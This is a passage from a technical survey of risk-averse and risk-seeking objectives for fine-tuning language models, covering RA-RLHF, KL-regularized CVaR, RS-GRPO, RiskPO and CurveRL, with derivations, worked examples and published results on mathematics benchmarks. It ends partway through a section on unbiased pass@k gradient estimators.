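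The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, and the appendices add Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training used α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and testing used the levels in between. The tasks were IMDB, RealToxicityPrompts and Safe-RLHF, where the score is the negative of a harmfulness cost. The table shows the CVaR of raw scores at two test levels (higher is better):

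| Policy | Safe-RLHF, 0.2 | Safe-RLHF, 0.8 | IMDB, 0.2 | IMDB, 0.8 | Toxicity, 0.2 | Toxicity, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 | −0.460 | −0.400 |
| RA-RLHF, trained at 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 | −0.105 | −0.086 |
| RA-RLHF, trained at 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 | −0.292 | −0.094 |
| RA-RLHF, trained at the test level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 | −0.104 | −0.079 |
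| Best of the five RA-RLHF models | 8.48 | 9.16 | 0.66 | 0.89 | −0.105 | −0.082 |
| Interpolation between two RA-RLHF models | 7.20 | 8.54 | 0.58 | 0.82 | −0.138 | −0.093 |
| Risk-conditioned policy | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 | −0.105 | −0.083 |

One risk-conditioned policy thus does about as well as a separate model for each risk level. Liu and colleagues say it beats the best of the five RA-RLHF models in most cases, but the differences are at most 0.06 on Safe-RLHF and 0.01 on the other tasks, well within the variation between runs. A language model judge preferred it to the best of the five in 53% to 58% of comparisons on Safe-RLHF and was close to evenly divided on the other two tasks. The practical gain is training and storing one model instead of five.

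The table has some weaknesses as evidence for risk aversion. It has no ordinary RLHF baseline, and the nearest substitute is RA-RLHF trained at 0.9. The reported standard deviations for the untrained model are the same, up to rounding, on all three tasks, although the scores have very different scales, which suggests an error. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they relied mainly on automatic scores and that their method provides no way to choose α.

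### Why the regularized reward removes the risk

If the policy can be any distribution over responses, the training objective of Liu and colleagues has the same optimum as ordinary RLHF for every value of α.

To prove this, fix a prompt and let ρ be any risk measure with two properties: it returns constants unchanged, and it never exceeds the mean. CVaR has both properties at every α. So do the entropic criterion with negative λ, the mean minus a variance or Gini penalty, and CVaR nested over tokens. For any policy π,

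ρ(G) ≤ E_π[G] = J_β(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π_opt) ≤ β log Z

The first inequality is the second property of ρ, and the rest is the identity that gave the ordinary optimum. At that optimum, π_opt/π_ref = exp(r/β)/Z, so every response has the regularized reward

G = r − β log(π_opt/π_ref) = r − (r − β log Z) = β log Z

This doesn't depend on the response, so G is constant under π_opt and ρ(G) = β log Z, the upper limit. Any other policy has a positive KL divergence from π_opt and falls below that limit, so π_opt is the only optimum.

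In the three-response example with β = 1, the reference policy has regularized rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and its CVaR at α = 0.5 is 0. Under the ordinary optimum, all three responses have a regularized reward of 0.844, so there is no bad tail to avoid and CVaR is 0.844 at every α.

The constancy follows from the relation between reward and policy that DPO uses. It is a problem for safety because, at the ordinary optimum, a risk measure applied to G treats toxic and harmless responses the same. Suppose β = 1, and the reference policy gives a toxic response 1% of the time, with reward −5, and otherwise a harmless one with reward 0. The ordinary optimum lowers the toxic response's probability to about 1 in 15,000. The toxic response's regularized reward is then −0.01, the same as the harmless response's, because the large negative log-ratio offsets the low score.

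Mild risk-seeking, with λ below 1/β in the entropic criterion, doesn't change the optimum either. Hölder's inequality gives the same upper bound, and π_opt again attains it. At λ = 1/β, every policy that gives nonzero probability to all the reference policy's responses has the same value. Above 1/β, the criterion has no maximum, because lowering one response's probability toward zero raises its regularized reward without limit.

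The result also clarifies the theory of Liu and colleagues. They define a frontier, the best achievable CVaR at each α, and prove that a policy within ε of it at the training levels is within ε + 2Lh at all levels between them, where h is the gap between neighboring training levels and L bounds how fast the values can change with α. For an unrestricted policy, the frontier is flat, and π_opt reaches it at every α without taking α as an input. Their policy gradient is also zero at π_opt, because the expression in brackets is the same for every response and so acts only as a baseline.

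Their bound is too loose to confirm this flatness. L is at least the range of regularized rewards divided by the smallest α. With a smallest α of 0.1 and a gap h of 0.2, the term 2Lh is at least four times that range, which is more than any policy could fall short of the frontier.

### Risk across prompts

RA-RLHF pools responses to many prompts, so the proof for a single prompt doesn't cover it. Let V(x) = β log Z(x) be the best score for prompt x. These scores differ between prompts, and no policy can remove that difference. For any threshold η and any policy,

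E_π[max(η − G, 0)] ≥ max(η − E_π[G], 0) ≥ max(η − V(x), 0)

The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second holds because no policy has an average score above V(x). Averaging over prompts and putting the result into Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula gives

CVaR_α(G) ≤ CVaR_α(V(x))

where the right-hand side is the mean of the lowest α fraction of the best scores. The ordinary optimum reaches this limit, because its regularized reward on every prompt is exactly V(x). It is therefore optimal for CVaR across prompts as well, at every α.

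The ordinary optimum need not be the only policy that maximizes CVaR. Suppose a second prompt, as common as the three-response one, has a reward of −1 whatever the model replies. With α = 0.5, the worst half of the outcomes all come from this second prompt, so CVaR is −1. Using the reference policy on the three-response prompt gives the same CVaR as using the ordinary optimum, because none of its regularized rewards there falls below −1, even though their average is lower.

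This freedom exists only on the easier prompts. When V(x) is below the α-quantile of the best scores, both steps hold with equality only if the policy is the ordinary optimum. So on the hardest prompts, a fully optimized RA-RLHF policy based on regularized reward would respond exactly as an ordinary RLHF policy does.

These results assume an unrestricted policy, which can choose any distribution over responses separately for each prompt. A real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, and this can create a conflict between mean reward and CVaR. Suppose a model can't distinguish an easy prompt from an equally common hard one, and the KL penalty is negligible. Response A scores 4 on the easy prompt and 0 on the hard one, and response B scores 2 and 1. Always answering A gives a mean of 2 and a CVaR of 0 at α = 0.5, while always answering B gives a mean of 1.5 and a CVaR of 1. A model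 that could distinguish the prompts would avoid the conflict by using A on the easy one and B on the hard one, for a mean of 2.5 and a CVaR of 1.

### A separate KL penalty

The alternative is to apply the risk measure to the raw reward and subtract the penalty afterwards:

CVaR_α(r) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

With Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, the problem for a single prompt becomes a search over η and π together. For a fixed η, the policy has to maximize

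η − E_π[max(η − r, 0)]/α − β KL(π‖π_ref)

This is ordinary KL-regularized training with −max(η − r, 0)/α in place of the reward. Its solution and value are therefore

π_η(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(−max(η − r, 0)/(αβ))

W(η) = η + β log E_ref[exp(−max(η − r, 0)/(αβ))]

The last step is to choose the η with the highest W. If the prompt has a finite number of possible rewards, only those rewards need checking as values of η, because for any policy one of them is a best threshold.

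Below the threshold, this policy reacts to rewards as if the KL coefficient were αβ instead of β, so a small α pushes hard against bad responses. Above the threshold, all responses keep their relative probabilities from the reference policy. For the three-response example with β = 1 and α = 0.5, the candidates compare as follows:

| Policy | Probabilities of rewards 0, 1, 2 | Mean reward | CVaR | KL | CVaR − KL |
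|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (η = 0) | 0.500, 0.400, 0.100 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary optimum | 0.215, 0.467, 0.318 | 1.10 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| η = 1 | 0.119, 0.705, 0.176 | 1.06 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| η = 2 | 0.056, 0.332, 0.612 | 1.56 | 1.11 | 0.92 | 0.19 |

The best policy has η = 1. It gives the worst and best responses less often than the ordinary optimum does, and the middle one more often. Its mean reward is slightly lower, a trade-off people usually expect from risk aversion.

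There is a second local maximum at η = 2. W falls from 0.43 at η = 1 to about 0.16 near η = 1.8, then rises to 0.19 at η = 2. The policy for η = 2 is the ordinary optimum for β = 0.5, because no reward exceeds the threshold. Any small change to that policy lowers the score, so gradient ascent could stop there. The problem isn't concave because CVaR is convex in the response probabilities, even though the KL penalty adds a concave term.

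At α = 0.1 and β = 1, a separate penalty lowers the optimal probability of the toxic response with reward −5 from 1 in 15,000 to about 2 in 10²⁴, and the KL divergence hardly changes. A finite training run couldn't reach that probability, since the model would stop producing the response long before then. But the objective keeps pushing the probability down past the point where the ordinary objective would stop.

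Under the same objective, it can also be optimal not to train at all. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the reference policy's pass rate is 0.1, and α and β are both 0.5. Ordinary RLHF would raise the pass rate to 0.45. The risk-averse objective has a local maximum at a pass rate of 0.86, but its score there is −0.075, below the reference policy's 0. The KL penalty outweighs the gain in CVaR, so the reference policy is optimal. Better sampling can't fix this form of blindness to success, because the objective itself causes it.

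Applying CVaR to raw rewards across prompts gives the same formula for π_η, with one η for all prompts. On prompts where every response scores above η, the policy stays at the reference policy. A fully trained model should therefore do worse on easy prompts than one trained with ordinary RLHF.

### What could explain the reported gains

The results of RA-RLHF do not match the unrestricted optimum of either objective. If the objective uses regularized reward, the policy should match ordinary RLHF on the hardest prompts, but RA-RLHF scored higher there. If it uses raw reward and a separate penalty, scores on the easiest prompts should fall, but Chaudhary and colleagues report higher scores across the whole range of prompts. The gains must have another source, and there are at least four candidates.

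One possible explanation for the improvement is that RA-RLHF devotes more of its updates to hard prompts, those with low scores, which alone could speed up learning on them. But the hardest prompts can't account for the whole improvement. GPT-J gained 0.40 on them and 0.23 on average, so they would have to make up 57% of the test set to produce the average gain by themselves. GPT-2 scored −2.59 on those prompts and −0.04 overall, which makes such a large share implausible. Training on negative reviews may have taught the model to turn positive more generally, which would help on other prompts too.

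Limited capacity could explain a real difference between the optima, since a small network may have to sacrifice easy prompts to do well on hard ones. If so, the average reward should fall as α falls. But in the IMDB tests of RA-RLHF, lowering α from 0.4 to 0.3 and then 0.2 raised the average reward from 1.57 to 1.74 and then 1.76, while perplexity rose from 46.3 to 47.5 and then 48.6. The results of Liu and colleagues are mixed. On IMDB, the RA-RLHF model trained at 0.1 did worse at the 0.8 level than the one trained at 0.9, as expected if capacity is the limit. On the other two tasks, the model trained at 0.1 did better at both levels.

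Incomplete training probably contributed to RA-RLHF's higher average reward. The IMDB run had 194 batches of 128 prompts, about one pass through the 25,000 training reviews, and the GPT-J run didn't complete a full pass. At the same β, a fully trained ordinary RLHF policy would have the highest average regularized reward on the training prompts of any policy the network can represent. A risk-averse policy could exceed that policy's raw average reward only by incurring a larger KL penalty. At β = 0.2, a lead of 0.23 would require at least 1.15 more units of KL. If RA-RLHF's KL divergence wasn't that much larger, ordinary RLHF had not reached its optimum.

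The remaining candidate explanation is the changing KL coefficient, β, which RA-RLHF adjusts using only the responses it keeps. Near the ordinary optimum, the lowest-scoring responses to a prompt also have the lowest log-ratios, so selecting by raw score would make the KL divergence look smaller than it is. The controller would then lower β and allow more drift, which would raise rewards and perplexity together, as in the experiments. This effect is limited, because with the published settings β can change by at most 0.26% per iteration and stays between 0.12 and 0.33 throughout the IMDB run.

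Risk-conditioned training gives every prompt equal weight in its objective, so the selection of hard prompts can't explain why its policy responds to α. Yet Liu and colleagues report that the scores of the worst responses change smoothly, and mostly in one direction, as α changes. By the central result, this can't happen at an unrestricted optimum, so either the 70-million-parameter model can't represent that optimum or training stopped before reaching it.

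An experiment to separate these explanations would train ordinary RLHF and RA-RLHF with the same fixed β until the regularized reward stops improving, and compare them at several model sizes. A third group would use ordinary RLHF on batches with extra hard prompts, chosen in advance by the reference policy's average score. Each explanation predicts a different outcome:

- If the selection of hard prompts is the cause, the third group should match RA-RLHF early in training.
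- If unfinished optimization is the cause, the gap should close with longer training.
- If the changing coefficient is the cause, fixing β should remove most of the gap from the start.
- If capacity is the cause, the gap should persist after long training, with a lower average regularized reward for RA-RLHF, and shrink in larger models.

Such a study should also report the KL divergence over all responses, and the CVaR of raw scores from many responses to each prompt. The average score on hard prompts can't show whether a model has become less likely to give a rare, very bad response.

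## Risk-seeking training on checkable answers, from 2025

RA-RLHF and risk-conditioned training are meant to prevent very bad responses. In mathematics and programming, a program can check each answer, so a user can sample many answers and keep one that works. A wrong attempt then does little harm, and success depends on whether at least one attempt is right. From 2025, researchers therefore tried risk-seeking criteria, which give extra weight to good outcomes.

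Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common training method for such tasks. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and multiplies each response's ∇ log π by an advantage, which is the response's reward minus the group's mean reward. The original version also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Jiang and colleagues trained five language models with GRPO and tested them on six sets of competition mathematics problems. GRPO raised average pass@1, the accuracy of a single try, for every model, but it didn't always raise pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of k tries. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, pass@1 rose from 9.9% to 11.8% while pass@32 fell from 27.9% to 21.0%. For Qwen2.5-7B, pass@1 rose from 13.4% to 20.2% while pass@32 fell slightly, from 34.4% to 33.7%. The other three models improved on both pass@1 and pass@32, but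 with more than 256 tries they did worse than before training.

Training can raise average pass@1 across prompts while lowering average pass@k, even though pass@k on a single prompt, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, rises with the pass rate p. Suppose two prompts have pass rates of 0.5 and 0.05, and training changes these to 0.9 and 0. Average pass@1 rises from 0.275 to 0.45, but average pass@32 falls from 0.90 to 0.50 because the model no longer ever solves the second prompt.

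Jiang and colleagues attribute the problem to starting from a pretrained model that already puts most of its probability on a few kinds of solution. Training on the mean reward tends to reinforce the best of those instead of finding a better one.

### RS-GRPO and the bandit test

Their method, RS-GRPO, maximizes the entropic criterion of each prompt's rewards, with positive λ, averaged over prompts. The advantage becomes

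A(x,y) = (1/λ) (exp(λr(x,y)) / E_π[exp(λr)] − 1)

In practice, the average over the N sampled responses replaces the expectation, which biases the estimate. The rest of GRPO stays the same. As λ approaches 0, the advantage becomes the reward minus the mean reward, which is the advantage in the paper's GRPO baseline because that baseline doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

The first test of the method was a bandit with 100 actions, each with a fixed reward. The best action has a reward of 1.0, and a separate peak has a reward of 0.6. The policy starts out concentrated on the lower peak. With the risk parameter λ below 4, it settled at 0.6, and with λ of 4 or more it reached 1.0. The optimum is the same at every λ, so λ changed only how the policy learned.

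Three lemmas describe a single exact gradient step for a policy with one adjustable parameter per action. The first is that the ordinary gradient can lower the probability of the best action if some other action is neither best nor worst. Suppose the actions are three responses with rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1 and probabilities of 0.10, 0.89 and 0.01. The mean reward is 0.544, so the third response has by far the largest advantage. But each parameter moves in proportion to probability times advantage, and the second response is so common that its parameter rises about eleven times as much as the third's, which lowers the third response's probability.

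The second lemma says that a large enough λ always raises the probability of the best action, and the third that beyond some point a larger λ raises it by less. The example shows both effects:

| λ | 0 | 4 | 8 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative change in the best response's probability, per unit of step size | −3.4% | +0.2% | +3.9% | +8.6% | +3.6% |

The proof of the second lemma shows that λ ≥ log(1/π₁)/Δ is sufficient, where π₁ is the probability of the best response and Δ is the difference between its reward and the next-best response's. Here the threshold is log(100)/0.4, or about 11.5.

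Progress slows at large λ because the ratio of exponentials can't exceed 1/π₁, while the factor 1/λ keeps shrinking. If the learning rate grew in proportion to λ, the improvement would level off instead of falling.

The lemmas also assume access to the exact gradient. A batch of 16 responses contains the third response only about 15% of the time, and no value of λ can reinforce a response that the model didn't sample.

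### Results on mathematics problems

For the main comparison, Jiang and colleagues used λ = 2 and 16 responses per prompt, and dropped prompts whose responses were all right or all wrong. The table shows pass@1 and pass@32 (in percent) for two models trained on the same problem set. AIME, HMMT and CMIMC are student competitions.

| Test | 1.5B, GRPO | 1.5B, RS-GRPO | 7B, GRPO | 7B, RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
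| AIME 2024 | 16.6 / 36.4 | 16.7 / 45.1 | 25.7 / 58.0 | 30.2 / 60.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.2 / 41.4 | 16.9 / 42.8 | 19.3 / 41.2 | 20.8 / 45.1 |
| HMMT 2024 | 6.3 / 16.3 | 7.2 / 19.9 | 10.2 / 26.2 | 11.6 / 29.4 |
| HMMT 2025 | 1.6 / 11.4 | 1.7 / 17.6 | 7.6 / 26.1 | 8.0 / 26.8 |
| CMIMC 2025 | 7.4 / 25.4 | 7.2 / 30.7 | 11.2 / 24.1 | 14.7 / 32.8 |
| MATH500 | 80.2 / 94.0 | 78.1 / 95.6 | 85.4 / 96.0 | 86.0 / 95.8 |
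| Average | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |

These results are for the Qwen2.5-Math models. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the averages rose from 27.7 and 48.1 under GRPO to 30.3 and 53.1. Every test except MATH500 has only 30 or 40 problems, so one problem is worth about 3 points, and many of the individual differences are no larger than that. The agreement across models and training sets is stronger evidence than any one row.

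RS-GRPO didn't always restore a model's pass@k to its level before training. On MATH500, Llama's pass@32 was 89.6% before training, 78.4% after GRPO and 83.8% after RS-GRPO. In tests with λ = 8 and up to 1,024 tries, RS-GRPO beat the untrained versions of the three models that GRPO had made worse beyond 256 tries, but it didn't beat the untrained Llama or Qwen2.5-7B.

RS-GRPO did not have the best pass@32 either. On the 7B model, a method by Mahdavi and co-authors that directly optimizes pass@k reached 51.0%, with a pass@1 of 26.2%. RS-GRPO's advantage is a better pass@1 at a similar pass@32. Raising λ increased the share of training problems that the model solved at least once, but slowed the growth of the average reward. Lowering λ during training, or adapting it to each prompt's difficulty, did not improve pass@1 over keeping λ at 2.

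RS-GRPO solves some problems that GRPO never does, but it is less reliable on others. In all, 8% of problems went from never solved under GRPO to solved up to 40% of the time under RS-GRPO, and 3% went the other way. Another 3% went from always solved to sometimes missed, and 1% went the other way.

There was no KL penalty in any of this training.

### What right-or-wrong rewards do to the criteria

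Jiang and colleagues scored every mathematics answer 1 or 0. The distribution of this reward depends only on the pass rate p, so every law-invariant criterion is a function h(p). Its gradient is h′(p)∇p, where ∇p is the ordinary policy gradient for the prompt, so the criterion only sets each prompt's weight, h′(p).

The last two columns give the weights for λ = 2, α = 0.2, c = 2 and k = 4:

| Criterion | h(p) | Weight h′(p) | At p = 0.1 | At p = 0.9 |
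|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Entropic | (1/λ) log(1 + p(e^λ − 1)) | (e^λ − 1)/(λ(1 + p(e^λ − 1))) | 1.95 | 0.47 |
| Lower-tail CVaR | max(0, 1 − (1 − p)/α) | 0 if p < 1 − α, otherwise 1/α | 0 | 5 |
| Variance penalty | p − cp(1 − p) | 1 − c + 2cp | −0.6 | 2.6 |
| Pass@k | 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ | k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ | 2.92 | 0.004 |
| GRPO limit | 2 arcsin √p | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| MaxRL | log p | 1/p | 10 | 1.11 |

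The GRPO row describes the original version of GRPO with a very large group. Dividing the advantage by the standard deviation √(p(1 − p)) divides the whole gradient by the same amount, and integrating the resulting weight gives the arcsine. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) derives this objective and also shows that training only on the correct answers (rejection sampling) maximizes something close to log p.

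Maximum Likelihood RL (MaxRL), which Tajwar and co-authors proposed in 2026, aims to maximize log p. Because log p = −Σ_k (1 − p)ᵏ/k, its gradient is the sum of the pass@k gradients for every k, each divided by k. The practical algorithm uses a finite number of terms, and using only the first gives the mean. Sun and colleagues prove that the entropic criterion also interpolates between the mean and log p. Its gradient approaches that of the mean as λ approaches 0, and λ times its gradient approaches that of log p as λ grows. They also reject the argument that log p must be best because maximum likelihood is optimal in statistics. That optimality assumes a fixed source of data, whereas here the policy generates its own.

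The two classical risk-averse criteria do badly on hard prompts. CVaR at α = 0.2 has no gradient until p exceeds 0.8, an extreme case of blindness to success. A variance penalty with c = 2 has a negative weight whenever p is below 0.25, because the criterion isn't monotone. With this penalty, a model that solves a problem 10% of the time scores 0.1 − 0.18 = −0.08 and can raise its score to 0 by learning to fail every time.

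Risk-seeking criteria instead give hard prompts priority. For the entropic criterion, the total size of the advantages in a group is proportional to p(1 − p)h′(p), which is largest at p = 1/(1 + exp(λ/2)). The peak is at 0.5 for λ = 0, 0.27 for λ = 2 and 0.018 for λ = 8. For pass@k, the peak is at 1/(k + 1). Jiang and colleagues used k = 4 for the rival methods, which puts the peak at 0.2, close to the peak for λ = 2. These two settings differ more on easy prompts. At p = 0.9, the entropic weight is over 100 times the pass@4 weight, which may explain why RS-GRPO kept a better pass@1.

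This also makes the word "risk-seeking" ambiguous. A criterion that is risk-seeking over the responses to one prompt is risk-averse across prompts, because for positive λ, h is concave in p, and its average over prompts falls when pass rates become more unequal around the same mean. At λ = 2, pass rates of 0.5 on two prompts give an average h of 0.72, while pass rates of 1 and 0 give 0.50.

Without a KL penalty, all the increasing criteria again share an optimum, p = 1, if the model can solve every prompt. A penalty would change that. The cheapest way to raise a pass rate from p₀ to p multiplies the probabilities of all the correct answers by the same factor, and the best p for a concave h then satisfies

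h′(p) = β [log(p/(1 − p)) − log(p₀/(1 − p₀))]

With p₀ = 0.01 and β = 0.5, training on the mean would stop at a pass rate of about 0.07, while training on the entropic criterion with λ = 2 would stop at about 0.17.

### RiskPO and bundles of questions

Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RiskPO*, also want to help with hard questions but call their method risk-averse, because they have the distribution across questions in mind. Their mixed value-at-risk objective is

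(1 + ω) α × (mean of the lowest α of scores) + (τ − α) × (mean between the α- and τ-quantiles)

With their settings of α = 0.2, τ = 0.8 and ω = 0.5, the lowest fifth of scores gets one and a half times the usual weight and the highest fifth gets none.

Such an objective needs more than two possible scores, so they group questions in fives. The model answers each question ten times, and the program sorts the answers into ten bundles, each with one answer to every question in the group. A bundle's score is its number of correct answers, from 0 to 5, and all five answers in it get the same advantage. If the 0.2-quantile of scores is 1 and the 0.8-quantile is 4, the advantages for scores 0 to 5 are −4.5, −3, −2, −1, 0 and 0.

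They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, again without a KL penalty, and compared it with GRPO and DAPO, a variant of GRPO with several engineering changes. The table gives pass@1 in percent:

| Test | GRPO | DAPO | RiskPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 33.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 26.6 | 33.3 |
| AMC | 56.6 | 58.6 | 60.8 |
| MATH500 | 79.2 | 78.2 | 81.8 |
| Minerva | 27.1 | 29.2 | 29.5 |
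| OlympiadBench | 39.6 | 40.6 | 41.2 |
| Average | 40.4 | 43.9 | 46.7 |

Much of the lead over DAPO comes from the two AIME tests, where it is one problem out of 30 in 2025 and two in 2024. On the other four tests, the average lead is 1.7 points. Gains over DAPO on programming and on geometry problems with diagrams are below 1 point. Ren and colleagues' learning curves also show a wider lead over GRPO in pass@8 and pass@16 than in pass@1.

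Bundling five questions lets the reward take more values, but on average it doesn't favor hard questions. The questions in a bundle are drawn independently at random, and each gets one answer. Before the draw, each answer therefore has the same probability of being correct, the average pass rate over all questions, independently of the other four. The bundle's score has a binomial distribution that depends on the policy only through that average. Any law-invariant measure of the score is then a function of the average pass rate, so its exact gradient is a multiple of the gradient of mean accuracy. A question's weight depends on the results on the other four questions, not on its own difficulty.

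The same reasoning limits another claimed benefit. Ren and colleagues point out that their advantages are nonzero even when all ten answers to a question are wrong, a case in which GRPO has no signal. But if the model can't solve the question at all, those advantages reflect only the other questions, and their effect on this one averages to zero.

The improvement probably comes from how the algorithm behaves with noisy, clipped updates. One possible reason is that none of the advantages is positive, so training only lowers the probability of the answers it has sampled, which tends to spread probability over others. Jiang and colleagues saw the reverse with a pass@k method whose advantages are never negative. The policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, collapsed quickly, and the method performed poorly.

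Entropy is also central to Ren and colleagues' case for their method. They prove that a small training step lowers entropy when likelier responses have higher advantages. They also prove that their objective weakens this link between likelihood and advantage if the model is most confident at both ends of the reward distribution. They checked this assumption about confidence by comparing questions with different average rewards, but the theorem is about different responses to one question.

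In another test, a risk-seeking version that emphasized the top of the distribution lost entropy rapidly and stalled at 54% on the MATH test set. The risk-averse version kept its entropy near 0.2 and reached 56%. Both versions push in the same direction in expectation, so this difference too must come from the size and noise of the steps. Average accuracy on two easier tests also varied with bundle size. It was 65.8% with single questions, 68.3% with bundles of five and 66.7% with bundles of ten, compared with 66.6% for GRPO.

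### CurveRL's quantile weights

CurveRL, the method of Sun and colleagues, applies a criterion to the pass rates themselves, so a prompt's weight does depend on its own difficulty. It also depends on how the prompt compares with others. Let F(p) be the share of recent prompts with a pass rate of at most p, and f the corresponding density. CurveRL maximizes the average of log F(p), which gives each prompt the weight

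w(p) = f(p)/F(p)

The denominator gives more weight to prompts that are hard relative to the rest, and the numerator gives more weight to pass rates that are common at that stage of training. The program estimates F from the last ten batches and holds it fixed during each update. If F always matched the current policy, F(p) would be uniformly distributed under any policy, and the objective would be constant.

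With eight responses per prompt, and leaving out prompts that the model always or never solves, there are seven possible pass rates. The weights might change as follows (the shares are invented):

| Pass rate | 1/8 | 2/8 | 3/8 | 4/8 | 5/8 | 6/8 | 7/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts, early | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Weight, early | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
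| Share of prompts, late | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Weight, late | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| MaxRL weight, rescaled | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

When most prompts are hard, CurveRL concentrates more weight on the hardest ones than MaxRL does, but when most are easy, it spreads weight more evenly than MaxRL. The two weighting rules would be the same if pass rates were uniformly distributed.

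Sun and colleagues trained two models with the same program, changing only the weights. The table shows pass@1 and pass@64 for Qwen3-4B-Base, in percent:

| Test | Before training | GRPO | MaxRL | CurveRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.9 / 44.3 | 19.1 / 48.6 | 18.9 / 52.6 | 19.6 / 55.6 |
| BeyondAIME | 4.0 / 23.8 | 8.0 / 29.0 | 8.2 / 32.5 | 8.3 / 40.4 |
| HMMT 2025 | 1.0 / 22.5 | 5.8 / 19.0 | 7.9 / 27.8 | 9.0 / 32.4 |
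| HMMT 2026 | 3.0 / 20.6 | 9.9 / 27.2 | 11.8 / 33.9 | 11.9 / 40.9 |
| MATH-500 | 67.5 / 95.7 | 82.8 / 94.7 | 85.1 / 96.6 | 84.5 / 97.7 |
| Average | 16.5 / 41.4 | 25.1 / 43.7 | 26.4 / 48.7 | 26.7 / 53.4 |

For the 1.7-billion-parameter version, the averages were 16.1 and 32.6 with GRPO, 16.9 and 37.7 with MaxRL, and 17.1 and 39.9 with CurveRL. GRPO again had a lower pass@64 than the untrained model (33.8).

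CurveRL and MaxRL score almost the same on pass@1, so CurveRL's gain is in pass@64. Estimating F from one batch or 50 batches, instead of ten, lowered average pass@64 by about 2 points. The comparison included no fixed rule steeper than 1/p, so it can't show whether CurveRL gains from adapting its weights or from favoring hard prompts more strongly early on.

### Reweighting or risk preference

One objection to these results is that the gains come from emphasizing certain prompts and have little to do with risk. With right-or-wrong rewards, an entropic criterion has the same expected update as ordinary training with a weight on each prompt, and sampling hard prompts more often would have the same effect. Sun and colleagues accordingly treat the entropic criterion as one of several prompt-weighting rules. On this view, pass@k falls when updates for one prompt harm performance on another, and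 heavier weights protect the prompts most likely to be harmed. They cite Barakat and co-authors (2026), who attribute the conflict between pass@1 and pass@k to such interference.

The theory behind RS-GRPO doesn't settle this for the mathematics experiments, because its lemma about the ordinary gradient's failure requires a response with an intermediate reward. If every response scores 0 or 1, correct responses have positive advantages and wrong ones have negative advantages, so an ordinary step always raises p in the lemma's setting.

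With continuous rewards, though, the criterion changes the relative advantages of responses to the same prompt. Jiang and colleagues show that the advantage is linear in the reward at λ = 0 and becomes more like a step function as λ grows, with high values only near the maximum reward. In the three-response example, the best response's probability fell at λ = 0 but rose at λ = 4, and no positive weight on the whole prompt could have reversed the direction. Reweighting can't explain the 100-armed bandit result either, because the bandit has only one prompt. Risk preference can therefore have an effect separate from prompt reweighting in principle, but the evidence is a small simulation, since all their language-model training used rewards of 0 and 1.

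Graded rewards matter most when the goal is the best single result, as in a search for a better algorithm or mathematical construction. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) uses an entropic objective for this purpose. Suppose one policy always produces a result worth 0.8, and another produces 1.0 in 1% of attempts and 0.5 otherwise. The first has the higher mean, but 500 attempts with the second have over a 99% chance of producing at least one result worth 1.0. The entropic objective gives the second policy a higher score only when λ exceeds about log(100)/0.2, or 23. At λ = 2, the value that worked best on right-or-wrong answers, the first still scores higher.

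## Bias when risk is estimated from a few responses

Fine-tuning removes the double-sampling problem that made variance gradients hard for classical agents, because the program can sample the same prompt as often as it likes. Write g_i for ∇ log π(y_i|x), where y_i is the i-th of N responses and r_i its reward. The variance is half the mean squared difference between two independent rewards, so

∇Var(r) = ½E[(r₁ − r₂)²(g₁ + g₂)] = E[(r₁ − r₂)² g₁]

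Averaging over all pairs in a group gives an estimator that is unbiased for any N of at least 2:

(1/N) Σ_i g_i × (1/(N − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} (r_i − r_j)²

The unbiased estimate of the variance gradient weights each response by the mean squared distance between its reward and the others. The plug-in estimate uses the squared distance from the group's mean reward. This squared distance equals 1/N² times a sum of (N − 1)² products of reward differences, and each product, multiplied by g_i, averages to ∇Var(r). The plug-in estimate therefore averages ((N − 1)/N)² times the true gradient. The usual estimate of the mean reward's gradient is also too small on average, by a factor of (N − 1)/N, so using both estimates in effect multiplies the variance penalty c by (N − 1)/N. With four responses, the effective penalty is 0.75c.

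### Unbiased estimates of pass@k

Pass@k is another criterion that a group can estimate without bias. Let m be the number of correct responses among the N, and let C(a,b) be the number of ways to choose b items from a. If k is at most N, the estimate is

1 − C(N − m, k)/C(N, k)

which is the chance that k responses drawn from the group include a correct one. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, derive a matching gradient estimator. It gives every correct response a weight of k/N. A wrong response gets k/N times the chance that k − 1 of the other responses, drawn at random, include a correct one. With N = 4, k = 2 and one correct response, the weights are 1/2 for the correct response and 1/6 for each wrong one.

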